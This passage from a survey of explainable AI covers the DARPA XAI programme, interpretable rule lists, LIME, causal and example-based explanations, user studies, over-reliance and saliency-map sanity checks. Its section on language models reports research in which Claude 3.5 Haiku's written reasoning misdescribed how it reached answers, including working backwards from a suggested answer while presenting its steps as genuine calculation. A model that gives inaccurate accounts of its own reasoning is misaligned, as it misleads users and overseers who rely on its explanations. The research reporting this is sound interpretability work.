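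The system chooses its answer first, then generates the explanation from the image, the question and that answer. The explanation component, which is separate from the part that chose the answer, also produces the highlighting. Nothing in the 2018 design forces the highlighted area to match the area that determined the answer, although *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier account of the system, argues that highlighting makes the system partly introspective. Park and colleagues asked people whether the sentences were at least as good as human ones, which measures how convincing the sentences are rather than whether they are faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues, from the same team, wrote that separately trained explainers like these "do not produce high-fidelity explanations".

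#### Written reasoning in language models

Language models now write explanations much more fluently than the Berkeley systems did, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike the Berkeley systems' explanations, these written steps can help produce the answer, because each word a language model generates depends on the words before it. The steps can also be irrelevant to the answer or misdescribe how the model reached it.

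Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku links Dallas to Austin, also examined how it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another determined its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

In another test, the researchers gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. Its written steps gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, which looks like ordinary working. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a value that fit. For a simpler problem with a square root, the written steps matched the internal ones.

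These are selected cases from one small model, so they show that written reasoning can be unfaithful but not how often it is. Larger and newer models can make a related error. Leading models of 2025 described medical images that nobody had given them, mentioning typical features without evidence, as the bird system did.

A user without access to the model's internals can sometimes detect the problem by changing the prompt, for example by removing the suggested answer, and asking again. If the answer changes but the original reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, the reasoning left out something that affected the answer. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to get more direct evidence.

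### Interpretable models

#### A Bayesian rule list

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies gives the prediction. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, developed a method for learning such lists from data. They applied it to the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Within a year of diagnosis, 14 per cent of the patients had a stroke. One of the resulting lists reads as follows:

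| Order | If the patient has or is | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | A cerebrovascular disorder, which indicates an earlier stroke | 47.8% |
| 3 | A history of "mini-strokes" | 23.8% |
| 4 | A narrowed or blocked carotid artery without tissue death | 15.8% |
| 5 | An altered state of consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% |
| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
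| 7 | Anyone else | 8.7% |

For a 65-year-old whose only relevant history is a mini-stroke, the first two rules don't apply and the third gives a risk of 23.8 per cent. Without the mini-stroke, the same patient would reach the sixth rule, which gives a risk of 4.6 per cent. Because the rules are applied in order, a patient with both an earlier stroke and a mini-stroke stops at the second rule, and the 23.8 per cent applies only to people who match neither of the first two.

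To learn the list, the program first collects every condition that applies to at least 10 per cent of patients and combines no more than two facts. This produced more than 2,000 candidates. It then starts from a random list and repeatedly tries to add, remove or move a condition. It judges each list by

P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

The first factor on the right is high if the list separates patients who had strokes from those who didn't. The second is high if the list is short and its conditions are simple. Without the second factor, the program could keep adding rules that fit chance patterns in the data. The risk printed beside each rule is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of patients who reach the rule and *s* is how many of them had a stroke. If 98 patients reached a rule and 57 had a stroke, the risk would be 58/100, or 58 per cent. Adding 1 and 2 keeps a rule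 that covers very few patients from producing a risk of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

The single list had an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.774 for random forests and 0.721 for CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already used. The list therefore ranks about 18 more of every thousand pairs of patients wrongly than random forests do, but it is clearly better than CHADS₂. Letham and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by averaging the predictions of many lists, which raised the AUC to 0.775. But the averaged model is no longer readable, so this method involves a small trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

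The list shows exactly how it reaches a prediction, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusions from it. High blood pressure and diabetes are both in CHADS₂ but absent from the list. Their absence means only that the program could predict well without them, not that they are harmless. A rule can also reflect how hospitals treat patients, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia project. Like other readable models, the list also needs inputs with clear names, which photographs lack.

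#### And-or graphs and logic models

One way to give images such names is to describe them as combinations of parts. The University of California, Los Angeles used and-or graphs for this. An "and" node requires all its parts to be present, while an "or" node requires only one of several alternatives. A cat might consist of a head and a body, and the body might be either standing or curled up.

In a simple version, separate detectors estimate how likely each part is to be present, and the program multiplies the values at "and" nodes and takes the highest value at "or" nodes. If the detectors give 0.9 for a head, 0.2 for a standing body and 0.7 for a curled one, the score for a cat is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The program can then explain that it found a head and a curled-up body. It records the alternatives it chose in a parse graph.

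According to Gunning and Aha, the Los Angeles team's parse graphs covered space, time and causes. Their system could explain how the parts fitted together, what would have happened if a robot had acted differently, and why an action was worth taking. A user could ask about these in a dialogue, and the system would find the relevant part of the graph.

People have to decide which parts and relations the graph can contain, which is manageable for everyday kitchen tasks but much harder for any scene a surveillance camera might record. The graph may also lose accuracy because it can't use patterns outside its vocabulary, and a mistake by one detector affects every conclusion that depends on it. The detectors are usually neural networks, as they were in Los Angeles. If the head detector responds to a round cushion, the explanation will include a head, with no sign of the error.

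The University of Texas at Dallas based its system on tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees. These models restrict how facts can depend on one another so that a computer can quickly answer questions about them, such as how likely someone in a video is to be making a salad if a knife and a cucumber are visible. The team combined the models with neural networks to improve accuracy. Users could explore the model, correct it and add background knowledge. This addressed the hardest of DARPA's goals, correcting a mistake, more directly than a saliency map could. However, correcting the logic would not repair a faulty detector that the logic relied on.

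As of 2025–2026, researchers use interpretable models mainly for tabular data. For images and text, they mostly try to explain neural networks instead of replacing them.

### Model induction

#### Fitting a simple model with LIME

A bank or hospital that already uses an opaque model may not be able to replace it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

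*L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the opaque model and *x* is the input whose prediction needs explaining. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. In the usual version,

*L* = Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where each *z* is an altered copy and the weight π*ₓ*(*z*) is larger for copies that are more like the original.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that an online message comes from a discussion group about atheism rather than one about Christianity. The message contains the words "Posting" and "God", and the explanation may use only one of them. LIME deletes words in every combination:

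| Words left in the message | Model's output | Weight | Best *g* using only "Posting" | Best *g* using only "God" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| "Posting" | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| "God" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

The weighted error *L* is 0.005 for the "Posting" version and 0.18 for the "God" version, so LIME selects the first. Its formula is *g* = 0.23 + 0.60 × "Posting", where "Posting" is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The explanation for the user is that this word raises the probability of atheism by about 60 percentage points.

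Ribeiro and colleagues found almost exactly this in a real classifier that was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the messages' headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The explanation exposed a shortcut that the test score had hidden, because anyone can see that "Posting" is irrelevant to atheism. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk would need to know much more to spot the problem.

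The simple model can be a poor imitation of the opaque one. If the opaque model predicted atheism when exactly one of the two words was present, no formula that gives each word a fixed weight could describe it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure how well *g* fits and report this to the user. The explanation also depends on what LIME alters. For images, it hides patches, so it can't explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint, which is present in every patch.

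The explanation also applies only near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that helps users judge the whole model by picking a small, varied set of predictions to explain. It can still miss failures that occur only in unusual cases. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds for a random forest on a laptop and about 10 minutes for a large image network.

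#### Learning causes with CAMEL

Hiding a patch of pixels shows that the patch mattered, but users want to know whether the model would have detected a pedestrian without the head or in brighter clothes. Charles River Analytics tried to answer such questions with CAMEL (causal models to explain learning). *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) describes the version for image networks, which needs access to the network's internals.

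1. The researchers train small networks called autoencoders to compress the activity of several layers into a few maps. The training favours maps that are smooth, sparse and easy to interpret.
2. People look at what each map responds to. One might respond to heads and another to legs.
3. The researchers change one map at a time, pass the altered activity through the rest of the network and record how the output changes.
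4. From these experiments they learn a causal model, a graph that links the input to the concepts and the concepts to the output.

The effect of removing the head, for instance, is

P(pedestrian | do(no head)) − P(pedestrian)

The word "do" means that the researchers removed the head themselves instead of looking for images without one. Images found that way may also be dark or blurred, and either of those could explain a missed pedestrian. If the probability of "pedestrian" falls from 0.85 to 0.30 after the change, the effect is −0.55. The program averages such effects over the values that a concept could plausibly have, and the concepts with the largest averages go into the explanation.

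Changing single neurons could produce combinations of activity that no real image would cause, so changing the compressed maps is safer. But the autoencoders' training puts much more weight on preserving the network's final answer than on reproducing its activity exactly. This makes the maps easier to read, but they may divide the image differently than the network does. For example, a map that people call "head" may include shoulders or a patch of sky.

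For game-playing agents, the team used variables that players already knew, such as the number of enemies or a soldier's health. An explanation in StarCraft II might attribute an attack to the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of the agent's soldiers. Druce and colleagues explain that even an accurate causal model doesn't determine which explanation to give, because many different changes would usually have altered the agent's decision. Some are large changes to one condition, and others are small changes to several.

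Druce and colleagues compare choosing a causal explanation to asking why some flowers died. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen of England had. People blame the gardener because watering was the gardener's job, but the causal model contains both facts and doesn't indicate which one to mention. Druce and colleagues call ranking such explanations automatically an open research problem. Causal models also need an agent that reacts consistently to changes, and the Amidar agent, with its memorised moves, did not do so.

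#### Explaining with examples

Instead of describing a model, the team at Rutgers University showed people examples of its behaviour. Their method, Bayesian teaching, selects the examples most likely to lead a user to the model's own conclusion. To do this, it needs a mathematical account of how the user learns. It usually assumes that the user weighs several hypotheses and updates them by Bayes's rule:

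P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*) / Σ P(*D* | *h*′) × P(*h*′)

*D* is a set of examples, *h* is the hypothesis the user should reach, and the sum runs over all hypotheses *h*′ that the user considers. The method searches for the *D* that maximizes P(*h* | *D*).

Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs on X-rays from the edge of the lung, but a radiologist thinks it equally likely that the model detects chest tubes instead. An X-ray that shows both the edge and a tube, labelled "yes" by the model, fits both hypotheses equally well, so the radiologist stays at 50 per cent. An X-ray that shows the edge but no tube, also labelled "yes", might have a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. This example should make the radiologist 90 per cent sure that the model uses the edge, so the method chooses it.

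According to Turek, Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on a system of this kind for detecting collapsed lungs. It shows a patient's X-ray beside examples the model has learnt to classify as collapsed and not collapsed. A radiologist can compare the images without knowing about neural networks, and developers can use the same examples to check the model.

The examples work only if the assumptions about the user are roughly right. If the radiologist never considers that the model might use the hospital's mark in the corner, no example will lead them to that hypothesis. Good teaching can also be dangerous when the model is wrong, because examples that are useful for predicting its answer can also persuade the radiologist to accept it, which reduces appropriate trust.

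Model induction remains common because it needs little access to the model. In 2026 researchers still use separate tools to explain opaque models of tabular data. Others apply the same idea to language models. In *AuditBench*, for example, an auditing agent questions a model and then describes its behaviour in words. Like LIME, the agent learns only from how the model responds to the inputs it tries.

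## Whether explanations helped the people who used them

A radiologist can study well-chosen X-rays and still misjudge what the model will do with the next one. DARPA therefore had its teams test their explanations on people. The psychologists at IHMC worked out what the tests should measure.

### The IHMC model and its five measures

In the IHMC model, explanations affect performance and trust by changing the user's mental model. An operator who learns that the cat-seeking drone misses cats under trees can send it to open fields first and doubt its report that a wood contains no cats. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents these links as hypotheses that still need testing.

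Gunning and Aha list five measures of how well an explanation works:

| Measure | How researchers can obtain it |
|---|---|
| Goodness | Judges check the explanation against criteria such as clarity and precision |
| Satisfaction | Users rate how complete, useful and accurate they find it |
| Understanding | Users predict what the system will do, or describe how it works |
| Task performance | Users do the task with the system, and researchers count the successes |
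| Appropriate trust | Researchers compare when users rely on the system with when it is right |

Hoffman and colleagues wanted researchers who had not built the system to judge the goodness of its explanations, while users rate their satisfaction with the explanations after working with the system.

The plan for the first evaluations included four test conditions:

1. The system gives no explanations.
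2. It explains every decision.
3. It gives only partial explanations.
4. Users work with a leading system that can't explain itself.

The first two conditions use the same system, so any difference between them comes from the explanations. Partial explanations show which parts of an explanation matter. The fourth condition is there in case a team made its model less accurate in order to make it explainable. Users might then do better with explanations than without them, but worse than with an ordinary opaque system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), another report from the programme, therefore counts the AI's capability as part of performance.

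### Why satisfaction can rise when understanding does not

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system, and this feeling can be mistaken. Suppose the cat model relies on sofas, but its explanations mention only fur and whiskers. A user may find these explanations clear and complete, and so wrongly expect the model to recognise a cat on a lawn.

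To check their satisfaction questionnaire, the IHMC team asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance with so few people. The researchers had deliberately made the bad explanations sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors, so the questionnaire can probably detect a clumsy explanation. The test doesn't show that it can detect a fluent but false one.

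People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Asking them to explain the system in their own words can correct this. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users rated their understanding lower after a test of their mental models.

Better understanding doesn't guarantee better performance either. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it. Shymanski reports that Buçinca and colleagues argue that neither users' ratings nor tests of their mental models are good predictors of how well a person and an AI will work together. They recommend measuring joint performance directly. That is the right test of whether an explanation is useful, but researchers still need to measure understanding to learn why performance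 changed.

### The programme's 12,700 participants

According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on a website that pays people for small tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

According to Turek, explanations improve users' performance only if the task is hard enough. They are more helpful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But the mental effort of interpreting them can make users perform worse.

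The effort of reading explanations matters more as systems improve, because there are fewer errors to catch. Suppose explanations let a user catch half of a system's errors. Reading 200 explanations would then prevent about 33 errors if the system fails in one case out of three, but only one error if it fails in one case out of 100.

Turek also reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, which is a finding about satisfaction. In Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, letting users advise the system increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The slides don't show whether the extra trust was appropriate. The individual studies are better evidence, because the slides give no effect sizes for any of these lessons and cite a report from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

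### StarCraft II with planted faults

Charles River Analytics built its main user study around a small battle in StarCraft II. The player has two groups of five marines and must defend a base against waves of three enemies. The player can control both groups or hand one to a reinforcement-learning agent. Each surviving marine earns 20 points and an undamaged supply depot earns 100, so a perfect wave is worth 300.

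The team trained the agent to fail in certain situations by walking towards the enemies without attacking them. It did this, for example, whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agent performed badly in about a third of the waves, so players needed to know when to use it.

The participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours but had no background in AI. The researchers recorded their scores and mental models when they played alone, when they played with the agent's help, and again after they studied explanations of its actions. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved both mental models and joint performance, and that they found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Players became better at choosing when to use the agent. Some also worked around its faults, for example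 by moving their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

Many participants nevertheless held on to mistaken beliefs about the agent. Several called it terrible after a few failures and were reluctant to use it again. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Others described the agent as if it were a person, saying it was "scared of the big enemies", when it was following a much simpler rule. To correct these beliefs, the researchers had participants read explanations aloud, think about what they meant, and compare clear examples of good and bad play.

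This is good evidence that explanations can improve performance as well as satisfaction, but the conditions were favourable. The planted faults depended on the position, health and number of units, and the explanations used similar terms. An agent that has only memorised its moves, as the Amidar agent had, has no such rule to explain. An experimenter also guided participants through the explanations, and an analyst at work may not have that help. Druce and colleagues don't give the number of participants, so the precision of the results is hard to judge.

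The team's first attempt at a StarCraft II study had little success because the game was too complex. Participants had about an hour with the explanations, too little time for someone without a background in AI to learn how a sophisticated agent would behave in so many situations. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less capable agent may sometimes make a better partner than a stronger but less predictable one.

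### Four kinds of explanation and no clear winner

Oregon State University also used strategy games, but it asked people to assess an agent instead of playing alongside it. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe a series of studies that began with 124 participants. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and had to choose which one to attack. Each participant was in one of four groups:

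- no explanations
- saliency maps
- bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action
- both maps and bars

For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would do, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group with both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with no explanations. For predictions, the bars helped more than the maps, but success in every group varied widely from one decision to the next. No group showed signs of improving with practice. The descriptions alone support giving users both kinds of explanation, but the predictions provide much weaker support for this.

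Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an agent that lacked a coherent model of its game. They built a second agent that planned ahead by predicting how a StarCraft II battle would unfold, and showed its predictions as a tree of possible moves. Eleven students studied this tree, while 11 others studied explanations that didn't show future moves. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second group made 20. This suggests that people used the tree more, but the tree also gave them more to talk about, and the count doesn't measure whether their statements were correct.

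#### The after-action review

The researchers then noticed that participants had to invent their own method of studying the agent while also trying to understand it. To help them, the team adapted the after-action review, a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. It has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
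3. For each decision under review, they establish what should happen.
4. The participant identifies what actually happened.
5. The participant describes why it happened.
6. The participant writes down what this decision has taught them.
7. After the last decision, the participant draws general conclusions about the agent.

In an early version, participants answered questions on index cards. They predicted the next three rounds, watched them, and then explained what had happened. Predicting first was meant to stop people from passively accepting whatever the agent did.

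In a later experiment, people who knew strategy games but not AI looked for ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for those who had the same explanations but no procedure. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports was correct. These differences came from the procedure. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

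Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an explanation is a form of learning, so users need teaching as well as information. The StarCraft II players at Charles River also had a structured lesson, which may partly explain why they improved. The IHMC psychologists later revised their model similarly. They had first treated an explanation as something the system delivers, but came to think that users have to explore a system and explain it to themselves.

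### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested Rutgers University's example-based explanations on seven radiology residents and one medical student, in a study of a network that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays.

In the first part, each participant diagnosed eight X-rays and predicted the network's answer for each. Before predicting, they saw a saliency map for that X-ray, along with four other X-rays and their saliency maps. The network had classified two of those four correctly and two incorrectly. Participants predicted the network's answer correctly for six of the eight X-rays on average, and all scored between five and seven.

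The researchers had chosen the X-rays so that the network was wrong on half of them. A doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly and assumed the network would agree would therefore have predicted only four of its answers. The participants did better, and a statistical analysis confirmed that they weren't simply projecting their own diagnoses onto the network.

But the saliency map made the network's answers much easier to predict. For each pixel, it showed the network's estimate of the probability that the pixel belonged to a collapsed lung. The network's answer depended on how many pixels had a high probability, so a participant who saw a large bright area could guess "yes" without knowing why the network had marked it. The result shows that people could read the map, but it is weak evidence that they understood the network. Turek's slides report that the radiologists predicted the algorithm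 better than they predicted the condition, but this is less impressive given how much the map revealed.

The other two parts tested trust. Participants saw the network's answer and decided whether they would certify the network for similar X-rays. They were more likely to do so when the answer was right, which Folke and colleagues interpret as appropriate trust. However, a trained doctor could do this without any explanation by checking the answer against her own diagnosis. One part provided saliency maps and the other added examples, but neither had a condition without explanations. With eight participants and no such comparison, the study can't show how much the explanations improved on the doctors' own judgement.

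### Predicting a system that answers questions about images

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) included a comparison without explanations and found no benefit from them. The study used a network that answers questions about images, such as "Is it raining?" DARPA helped fund the work, but the paper doesn't mention the XAI programme. Most of the researchers were at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which also belonged to the programme's Raytheon BBN team.

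The 280 participants, all online workers, each saw one question paired with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. In some groups, participants learnt after each of the first 50 images whether their prediction had been right. The researchers then tested everyone on the other 50 without feedback.

| Method of prediction | Whether the network would be right | The network's exact answer |
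|---|---|---|
| Always making the same guess | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The fixed guess in the first task was that the network would be right, and in the second that it would give its most common answer to the question. With feedback, people noticed, for example, that the network usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and that it was bad at counting people.

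The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation: the network's confidence in its top five answers, maps of the image areas and words it gave most weight to, and Grad-CAM saliency maps. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

The maps contained some useful information. A small network trained to predict the system's failures was right 73.1 per cent of the time when given the question and the Grad-CAM map, compared with 65 per cent when given the question and ordinary image features. The participants apparently couldn't extract this information from the maps. But the 280 people were spread over seven questions, two tasks and several combinations of feedback and explanation, so the groups were small and the study could have missed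 a modest benefit.

Explanations may still be useful for this kind of system. According to Gunning and Aha, early studies by SRI International found that its explanations of answers about images substantially improved users' performance. SRI measured success at a task, whereas Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how well people could predict the network's behaviour. Their study shows that practice with feedback, which requires only black-box access, can teach people a good deal about a system. An explanation that takes time to read should therefore have to help people more than the same time spent practising.

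### Over-reliance

An explanation can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the user either accepts its answer or gives the opposite one:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Informative | 72 | 5 | 87 |

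The persuasive explanation improves the user's score by four points, so it would look like a success in a simple comparison. But the user now accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones, and so can no longer tell them apart. The user also does worse than the system would alone. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise argues that explanations should increase trust only where the increase is justified.

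*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to this. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most tested older systems than today's language models.

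Newer systems may make over-reliance worse because they write fluently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier research in which people tended to believe long, plausible written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. It hypothesises that people would then dismiss good advice less often, without an equal rise in how often they accept bad advice.

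Another approach is to show only part of an explanation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment that highlighted the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasons for a decision. Users agreed with the AI more often but relied on it less when it was wrong. In an experiment on nutrition, Gajos and Mamykina gave people the AI's explanation without its recommendation. These people made better decisions and learnt more than those who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, probably because they had to think the problem through.

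Users can rely too much on the explanation itself. *Loss in Value*, a 2025 paper by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, describes 69 people who tried to predict the moves of an agent playing an expanded version of noughts and crosses. Thirty-four used the original explanations and 35 used a revised version, which included a list of the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. More than a third of the second group said this list was useful.

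The researchers scored each prediction by how much worse the agent rated it than the move it actually chose:

prediction error = |value of the agent's move − value of the predicted move|

The value of a move is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing, in percentage points. If the agent chose a move it valued at 60, predicting one it valued at 58 gives an error of 2, while predicting one it valued at −20 gives an error of 80. Ordinary scoring would count both predictions as equally wrong.

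On this measure, the two groups clearly differed on six of the 17 predictions. In three of the six, the game had continued much as before, so last turn's list was still a good guide. In the other three, the latest move had made the list out of date, but people often chose from it anyway. Right-or-wrong scoring revealed only one of the six differences. An explanation can therefore be popular, help in some situations and harm in others, and a standard test can miss almost all of these effects.

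### Do badly chosen tasks hide the benefits?

Defenders of explanations can reply that many experiments use tasks in which no explanation could help. People can tell a cat from a dog by looking, so a saliency map saves them no effort. But an analyst searching ten hours of video for two trucks can check the answer in seconds if an explanation gives the exact minute. The programme's lesson about difficulty supports this reply, as does the StarCraft II study, in which players had to manage two groups of marines at once and needed help.

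Convenient tasks can also exaggerate the benefits of explanations. The faults in the StarCraft II agent were frequent and followed simple rules, whereas a real system's faults may be rare and follow no simple rule. Harder tasks may increase over-reliance, because a user who can't solve the problem is less able to notice a bad explanation. If researchers blame the task whenever explanations fail to help, no result could count as evidence against explanations. Researchers should therefore decide before an experiment what the explanation would let users check and how much effort it would save.

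Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7 per cent, had tested their methods on people. The percentage somewhat overstates the problem, because many papers don't claim that their methods help people. But about half of those that did claim their methods were understandable to humans hadn't tested them on people. By that standard, DARPA's programme was unusually thorough, though its studies varied greatly in quality.

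## Whether explanation tools find the cause of a failure

In most of these studies, people used explanations to work with a system that someone else had built or to predict what it would do. A developer whose model has failed needs more from an explanation, because she has to find and remove the cause.

### The steps of a diagnosis

Suppose users complain that the cat model misses cats outdoors. Its developer could proceed like this:

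| Step | For the cat model | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Confirm that the model misses cats on lawns | Black-box access |
| Propose a cause | Suspect that the model relies on sofas | An idea, from experience, the data or an explanation |
| Intervene | Paste a sofa beside a cat on a lawn, switch off a "sofa" feature, or retrain without the sofa photographs | Black-box access, access to the internals, or the training data |
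| Repair | Add photographs of outdoor cats and retrain | The training data and the means to retrain |
| Check | Test the new model on outdoor photographs it has never received | Black-box access |

A readable model helps most with proposing a cause and repairing the fault. Developers can carry out most of the other steps of diagnosis on an opaque model. A doctor looking through the pneumonia model's curves can find the faulty asthma curve without having suspected it, and then redraw it. Explanation tools are meant to suggest possible causes to the developer of an opaque model, who can't find them by reading the model itself.

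*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a way to judge explanations by how much a faulty model's test score improves after people use them to repair it. This works only if the test data don't contain the shortcut the model learned. In the two-hospital example, a developer who stopped the best model from using the scanner's mark would lower its held-out accuracy, even though the repair was right.

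Testing the tools directly is difficult because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network. Schuster and Boge propose checking whether different tools agree, but they accept that all the tools could agree on a wrong explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault, so that they know what a good tool should find. They can also destroy what a network has learnt and check whether the tool's explanations change.

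### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the first. A scrambled network loses what it learnt, so a saliency map that explained the trained network should change a great deal. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, so their maps should also have differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

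Gradient maps, which show how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Grad-CAM, which applies a similar calculation to the last scanning layer, also passed. Guided Backpropagation failed. It also calculates gradients, but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in any image and has no learned parameters.

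Some methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient, and the digit remains visible even if the network is random. The outline of a bird in a photograph also survived several rounds of scrambling the network. But the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the scrambling began. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

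Researchers still test whether explanation maps change when a model's parameters do, but they sometimes draw conclusions the test can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps did change, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters, and a map that does so could still highlight the wrong region.

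### Planted faults in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the corresponding animal, so it had learnt to rely on the background. The researchers then compared the maps produced by 15 attribution methods with the maps they should have produced, on a scale where 1 means identical. The methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 when the expected map took account of how each method rated the background alone. When the expected map instead marked the whole background evenly, which was a stricter standard, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1.

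The tools were much worse at revealing another common fault, wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets of maps had similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly have used them to find the mislabelled images.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third kind, both models had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway.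 They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. People who knew less about the task might have paid more attention to the maps.

#### Known and unknown shortcuts

The testers could see the sky or the bamboo in every photograph. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanation tools help when a developer doesn't know what to look for. They planted three shortcuts in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one experiment, a network estimated children's ages from hand X-rays, and every training image of a child before puberty carried the tag. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images produced the associated answer more than 85 per cent of the time, and as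 clean if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

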